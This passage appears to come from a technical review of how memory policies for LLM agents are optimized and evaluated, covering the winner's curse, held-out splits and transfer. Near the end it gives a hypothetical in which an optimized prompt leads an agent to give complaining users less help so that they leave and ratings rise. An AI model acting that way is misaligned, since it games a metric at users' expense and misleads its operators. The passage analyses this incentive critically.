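| MemReader-4B | Eight samples for each of 3,000 examples | One number, combined from several checks | Model weights | GPT-4.1 mini can answer from its notes |
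| GRPO on the six tasks | 24,000 per task | One number | Model weights | Each model needs its own training |
| GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 per task | A score and a readable record | Prompts | Works, with a smaller gain |
| MemSkill | Five or six rounds of 100 training steps | One number for the controller, failed questions for the designer | Small networks and written skills | Works from LLaMA to Qwen |
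| ALMA | 43 designs, each tested on a set of games | A success rate and game records | Memory code | Works from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini |

The counts measure different things, since a run in GEPA is one question and a run in ALMA is one game. Still, the searches do much less scoring than GRPO and make up for it by reading records.

Prompts and code are text, so they can be used with another model. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score over the six tasks rose from 53.03 to 62.03, about three quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. In MemSkill, most of what transferred seems to be the evolved skills, because the trained controller scored only 36.15% on Qwen with the four original skills.

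A prompt can be readable without being general. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA on command-line tasks. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one phase of optimization and to 195 after another. Much of the new text consisted of lessons named after individual tasks.

### Why equal scores can hide different pressure

If search and reinforcement learning reached the same score on the same multi-session benchmark, this would not show that they had put the same pressure on writes. In the two-session example, raising the probability of saving the note from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.15 to the total, but so does improving the answers in session 2 by 0.15 while leaving the writes unchanged.

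*Learning User-Aware Recall* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model that rewrites search queries. It kept the stored memories frozen, so training could not affect memory writes. With Qwen2.5-7B, the system reached an F1 of 43.20 on LoCoMo. Memory-R1, which trained memory writes directly, reached 43.14 with the same base model and the same division of questions into training and test sets.

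A system can also save more of the right facts without answering more questions correctly. Kang and colleagues tested MemReader-4B on HaluMem, a benchmark that grades both stored entries and answers. The model saved 96.57% of the facts it should have but led to correct answers on only 56.99% of the questions. MemOS, an existing memory system, saved 74.07% of the facts and answered 67.23% of the questions correctly.

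The choice of answering model can shift a score as much as an optimizer does. *Uni-Mem* (2026) reports a LoCoMo judge score of 71.26% for Memory-R2, a later system trained with reinforcement learning, and 77.87% for a version that answers with a 120-billion-parameter model. MemReader-4B's 81.42% and Memory-R1's 62.74% cannot be compared either, because a stronger model answered the questions for MemReader-4B.

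### Lengthening the reward span

To measure cross-session pressure, a researcher has to vary the later reward and observe the memory writes. No published study seems to have done this for both search and reinforcement learning, but existing tools would be enough.

The researcher would prepare many fictitious users with five sessions each, as in the example of the nut allergy, and give both optimizers the same model, the same starting prompt and the same memory code. The agent would always go through all five sessions, so that the amount of experience stays constant. The only thing to vary is the *reward span* $h$, the number of sessions that count:

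$$J_h=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_h\,],\qquad h=1,\dots,5.$$

Reinforcement learning would credit a write in session 1 with the sum of rewards through session $h$, and the search would rank its candidates by the same sum. The reflector would receive only failures from those sessions. Each candidate and each training run would start with an empty store, so that earlier notes don't improve results over a short span.

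After optimization, the researcher would present a fixed set of new session 1 transcripts and record $w_h$, the share of planted facts that the agent saves. Some of these facts, like the allergy, would matter only in session 5, and others would never matter. The pressure to save the session 5 facts is $w_5-w_4$, the change in the share saved when the reward first includes session 5. The researcher would then compare the two optimizers' curves of $w_h$ against $h$, not their final scores.

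The shape of the curve would separate explanations that a single score combines. If the agent saves the allergy equally often at every span, the habit comes from the model's or the reflector's general knowledge, and the later reward had no effect. If saving rises sharply at $h=5$, the optimizer has responded to the reward in session 5. But if the share of useless facts the agent saves rises by the same amount, the optimizer has only taught it to save more. A short search might well get no further than this, because it chooses between only a few complete policies.

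In the two-session example, after one softmax draw from the five candidates, the average probability of writing was 0.31 higher with $h=2$ than with $h=1$. Reinforcement learning would have to run long enough to produce a similar difference before one could say that it and search exert equal pressure toward writing. Since the optimizers learn at different speeds, researchers should plot both differences against the number of sessions run.

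A cruder version of the test is already possible with *CMI-Mem* (2026), in which GRPO trains a model on a weighted mixture of two rewards:

$$r_t=\alpha\,r_t^{\text{now}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_t^{\text{questions}}.$$

The term $r_t^{\text{now}}$ scores the saved information by comparing it with the dialogue and the current store, and $r_t^{\text{questions}}$ depends on questions about the conversation. Training once with $\alpha=1$ and once with $\alpha=0$, then comparing the entries, would show how much the questions change the writes. But it would not isolate the effect of the span, because $r_t^{\text{now}}$ is designed to reward information worth keeping.

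Because single searches vary so much, each point on the curve would need several runs. Five runs at each of five spans would make 25 runs per optimizer. An M★ search on LoCoMo costs about $25, so 25 searches at that price would cost around $625. MemSkill's training takes 8 to 12 hours on one GPU, so 25 reinforcement learning runs of that length would take 200 to 300 GPU-hours.

As a quick final check, the researcher could restore the original prompt and present the same transcripts again. Any extra writes that remain would come from changed weights.

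## Whether selected gains survive new questions, users and tasks

A search over memory policies returns the policy that scored best on the sessions and questions used in the search. That policy may save what people generally need later, or only what the test questions cover. If several questions happen to be about allergies, the search may choose the rule "save health facts", and the score on those questions cannot show whether the rule helps other users.

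### What is new in a held-out test

A *held-out test* uses questions or tasks that the search never used for scoring or feedback. Its value depends on how much is new. New questions about the same conversations show whether a policy works beyond the individual questions used to select it, but a rule that suits those speakers and their hobbies will still help. Testing on new users removes that advantage. New tasks show whether the policy helps with other kinds of work, and a new model shows whether it depends on the behavior of the agent used in the search.

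| Study | What guided the search | What the reported test adds |
|---|---|---|
| *EvolveMem* | All 1,986 LoCoMo questions | Nothing on LoCoMo, but a new benchmark in one transfer test |
| Cheng and colleagues | Questions about simulated users | Later periods with the same users and questions |
| Pan and colleagues | Samples from 1,440 LoCoMo questions | 100 new questions about the same conversations |
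| Terranova and colleagues | One LoCoMo conversation | Nine other conversations |
| Yang and colleagues | 330 examples from 15 datasets | New examples, and LongMemEval |
| Xiong and colleagues | One set of games | New games of the same type, and a stronger model |
| *MemEvolve* | 60 web research tasks in each round | Other web research benchmarks, and other models |

Pan and colleagues let their programs store all 272 sessions from LoCoMo's ten conversations, so every person in the 100 test questions also appears in the material used in the search. The test therefore measures how well a program answers new questions about the same ten pairs of speakers. A standard error based on 100 questions leaves out the variation between people, for which the sample size is closer to ten. The researchers could have tested on new users by searching on seven conversations and holding out the other three.

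Filtering the data before splitting it also limits what a held-out test covers. Pan and colleagues removed the items marked as hard from PRBench, their benchmark of legal and financial questions, before the split, so their test cannot show how the evolved programs handle hard questions.

### A score on the questions that guided the search

*EvolveMem* searches for the settings $\theta$ that maximize average F1 over a set of evaluation questions $Q$. After each round, a language model diagnoses failures using a log that lists every question in $Q$ with the system's answer, the correct answer, the score and the retrieved entries.

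*EvolveMem* reports results on all 1,986 LoCoMo questions, and its comparison with other systems uses the 54.3% from the last search round. The headline score therefore comes from the same questions that guided the search. The paper mentions holding out two LoCoMo conversations to choose default values, but it describes no separate set for the final result.

The search could fit these questions in several ways. It used keywords missing from the store to guide each re-extraction of memories, so wrong answers could directly improve the store. It could also choose different settings for each of LoCoMo's question categories, but real users' questions don't come with category labels. The largest gain, from 45.4% to 54.3%, came in a final round that included a sweep over numerical settings.

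One ablation suggests that the fitting had little effect: without self-evolution, the system scored 52.27%, only two points lower. But the search had raised the score from 30.5%. These results are hard to reconcile unless the reduced version kept settings that the search had found. If it did not, most of the score came from parts that people had built. Searching on five conversations and testing on the other five would distinguish these possibilities.

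### The winner's curse

Even without any fitting, the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true quality. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose three memory policies each answer half of all questions correctly in the long run, and a search tests each on four questions. Each policy averages two correct answers, but the best score of the three averages 2.8, so the winner appears to be about 70% accurate. On four new questions, it would again average two.

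Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and $e$ the standard deviation of the noise in a score. If both are roughly normal, the genuine share of a lead is on average

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

With $s=0.04$ and 50 questions per candidate, $e$ is about 0.07 and the share is about a quarter, so a policy that scores 0.10 above the average candidate is probably only 0.025 better. With 1,986 questions, $e$ falls to about 0.011 and the share rises to 93%, so luck explains little of the score in *EvolveMem*. But more questions do not remove the effect of fitting, because a rule that a reflector wrote in response to those questions still does better on them than on new ones.

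Pan and colleagues ran their search five times, which lets us check for the curse. The table compares the average best score during the search with the same programs' average score on the held-out test.

| Benchmark | Best score during the search | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 0.308 | 0.421 |
| HealthBench, interpreting health data | 0.392 | 0.391 |
| PRBench, finance | 0.534 | 0.561 |

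The curse should make scores fall from the middle column to the right-hand one, but no benchmark shows a clear fall. The two sets of questions probably differ in difficulty, which could hide the effect. Pan and colleagues chose the scoring questions by grouping similar questions and taking one from each group, which gives unusual questions more weight than they have in the test. Scoring the unevolved starting programs on both sets would show the difference. The search already runs them on the scoring questions, so only the test runs would be new.

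A search can avoid the winner's curse by using its scores only to pick a few finalists, choosing between them on fresh questions, and reporting the winner's score on a third set. The extra testing costs little. Pan and colleagues spent $0.54 to run plain vector search on their 100 LoCoMo test questions, compared with about $25 to search for a better program. An evolved program costs somewhat more per question than vector search.

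### A higher average with a weaker category

The average score on new questions can rise while scores on some kinds of question fall. Pan and colleagues published the following F1 scores by category on LoCoMo. Their category labels are probably mixed up, but the argument depends only on the sizes of the categories.

| Category | Test questions | M★ | Mem0 | GEPA with vector search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
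| Single-hop | 18 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Temporal | 18 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Causal | 9 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 55 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Average from these rows | 100 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.303 |
| Published overall score | 100 | 0.459 | 0.373 | 0.300 |

Compared with GEPA with vector search, M★'s lower score on temporal questions reduced its overall average by 0.034, while its higher score on open-domain questions raised it by 0.11. The selected program would therefore be worse than GEPA with vector search for an assistant that mostly answers questions about dates.

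The last two rows of the table are a reason for caution. For all nine baselines in the paper, the average of the category scores is within 0.004 of the published overall score, but for M★ it is 0.053 lower. The category scores may come from a different run, or one of them may be wrong. The numbers would agree if the temporal score were 0.49 instead of 0.19, which would reverse the conclusion about temporal questions. They would also agree if the open-domain score were 0.61, which would leave that conclusion unchanged. Even if 0.19 is correct, it is based on only 18 questions, and the gap to 0.38 is about 1.5 standard errors.

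In ALFWorld's familiar rooms, M★ won six fewer games than GEPA with vector search. The whole difference came from cleaning tasks, where M★ won 5 of 12 and the baseline won 11. In unfamiliar rooms, where Pan and colleagues ran a separate search, M★ won 10 of 11 cleaning tasks. A developer who read only the average would not know which kind of task to fix.

### Moving a policy to another task

The published results on transfer seem to contradict each other. On each of three benchmarks, Pan and colleagues tested programs that they had evolved for other benchmarks. Five of the six transferred programs did worse than the simple starting program, and the program evolved for the benchmark itself always did best. *EvolveMem* and *MemEvolve*, however, report positive transfer.

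In *EvolveMem*, settings tuned on LoCoMo scored 54.3% on MemBench, a multiple-choice memory benchmark, without further tuning. The paper calls this effective transfer, but the table has no MemBench score for the untuned settings, so it is unclear whether the LoCoMo search helped. Two of the hand-made systems in the main comparison reached 57.1%. That comparison used 28 questions, where 15 correct answers give 53.6% and 16 give 57.1%, so the transfer test must have used other questions or another way of averaging.

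The search then continued on MemBench and reached 79.2%, compared with 67.9% for a search that began there. This suggests that starting on LoCoMo helped, although the continued search had also run for longer. Tuning on MemBench raised the LoCoMo score from 0.543 to 0.593. Since LoCoMo questions did not guide this tuning, the gain is evidence of transfer from MemBench to LoCoMo. It also means that the LoCoMo search had stopped well short of the best settings for that benchmark.

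*MemEvolve* has the broadest evidence of transfer. The researchers evolved the memory code on TaskCraft, froze it, and ran it on three other benchmarks, WebWalkerQA, xBench and GAIA. They also replaced GPT-5 mini, the model used for the search, with Kimi K2 or DeepSeek V3.2. The agent with the evolved memory outperformed the same agent without memory in all twelve comparisons.

The paper reports gains of 2.0 to 9.09% on unseen benchmarks and models. These are percentage points, and the range leaves out the largest gain, Kimi K2's rise from 52.35% to 69.41% on WebWalkerQA. The smallest gains are two tasks out of 100 on xBench, which could easily be chance. The twelve comparisons are consistent, which is more persuasive than any single result, although they share tasks and so are not independent. The evolved memory also beat seven hand-made memory systems on all three benchmarks, by six tasks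 on GAIA, three on xBench and two on WebWalkerQA.

### Why transfer worked in some studies

One explanation is that retrieval settings transfer more easily than whole programs. A program can contain task-specific rules, such as a list of synonyms for household chores, and Pan and colleagues attribute poor transfer to these rules. A setting such as the number of entries to fetch is unlikely to refer to a particular task. But *MemEvolve* also moved whole programs, and they kept working, so the amount of code cannot be the only cause.

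The similarity of the tasks explains more. The benchmarks in *MemEvolve* all require an agent to find information, mostly on the web, and LoCoMo and MemBench test memory for conversations. In contrast, Pan and colleagues moved programs between conversations, a household game and expert questions. *MemEvolve* also says that its designs are unlikely to transfer to very different tasks, such as physical action.

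The studies also use different baselines. In the test by Pan and colleagues, a transferred program has to beat a working memory system, but in the twelve comparisons of *MemEvolve* it only has to beat an agent without memory. Some programs that failed the stricter test might have passed the easier one.

No study varies these factors one at a time. An easy test would reuse existing programs. Pan and colleagues evolved separate programs for legal questions, financial questions, and two kinds of medical question. If similarity between tasks matters most, the legal program should beat the starting program on financial questions but not on ALFWorld.

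### Moving a policy to another model

Pan and colleagues did not measure how much their programs depend on the models they used. ALMA, the search by Xiong and colleagues, provides the best evidence on this point because its final tests used new games and a stronger model. Its designs raised the average success rate by about twice as many percentage points with that model, GPT-5 mini, as with GPT-5 nano, which played the games during the search.

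Xiong and colleagues conclude that the designs support stronger agents better. The stronger model's larger absolute gain may partly reflect the fact that GPT-5 nano won so few games that good advice could seldom help it win. In relative terms, the designs helped the weaker model more, doubling its success rate while raising the stronger model's by about 30%. Because the selected designs helped both models, they did not merely compensate for quirks of the weaker one.

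In a further test, the agent collected experience from 70 ALFWorld games in familiar rooms, then played new games in unfamiliar rooms while its memory continued to update. With the evolved design, it won 84.1% of the new games, more than with any hand-made design. However, Xiong and colleagues evolved a separate design for each type of game and did not report moving a design from one type to another, so their results do not bear on the failures that Pan and colleagues found.

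### People as the outer loop

A team that tries a memory prompt, checks a benchmark and keeps the better version is selecting memory policies by score, as an automated search does, but it seldom records how many versions it tried.

*EvolveMem*, for example, presents *entity swap* as a discovery of its diagnosis model. This method removes people's names from a query and searches again, which helps with LoCoMo's adversarial questions because they often attribute an event to the wrong speaker. The model may have identified when to use entity swap, but the initial settings already included it as an option, turned off. An option that suits one benchmark category so closely probably came from earlier work on that benchmark.

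Research on LoCoMo as a whole works similarly, with teams building on the designs that score well on its ten conversations. A careful split within one project cannot undo this, because the held-out questions have already influenced the published designs the project starts from. Carlsmith considers this kind of trial and error by researchers a weak form of selection, but over many papers it can still favour designs that suit LoCoMo.

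The scores of commercial products are hard to interpret for the same reason and because testing conditions vary. Pan and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.373 for Mem0 on questions that have an answer. *EvolveMem* reports 0.397, but that figure includes the adversarial questions and would be about 0.26 without them. Other LoCoMo scores reported for Mem0 include 45.68%, from Yan and colleagues, and 91.6, from its developer. The makers of Mem0 and its competitor Zep have publicly disputed each other's LoCoMo results. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, so settling the dispute would require an outside group to test both products with the same model, judge and unseen conversations.

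Live tests on users would avoid relying on overused benchmarks. A company could give memory prompt A to half of its users and prompt B to the other half, then compare the two groups' ratings over the following weeks. There seems to be no reliable, public first-hand account of a company choosing its memory prompts this way, so the likely effects have to be inferred from the design.

A live test uses real people with new needs, which no recorded benchmark can offer, but it also restores the incentive to influence them. Suppose 80 of 100 users rate the assistant 5 and 20 rate it 2, for an average of 4.4. If prompt B leads the agent to note who complains and give those users less help, ten of the dissatisfied users may leave. The average then rises to 4.67 although nobody has received better service, and the company keeps prompt B. This is the same incentive as in Krueger and colleagues' news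 recommender, but with real users.

The company could prevent this error by counting everyone who started the test. In both cases, 80% of the original 100 users give a rating of 5, so prompt B would show no gain. The company would still have to decide how long to run the test, because a two-week comparison would miss any benefit or harm that a note first causes after a month. And if the company tries twenty prompts this way, the winner's rating will overstate its quality, just as a benchmark score does.
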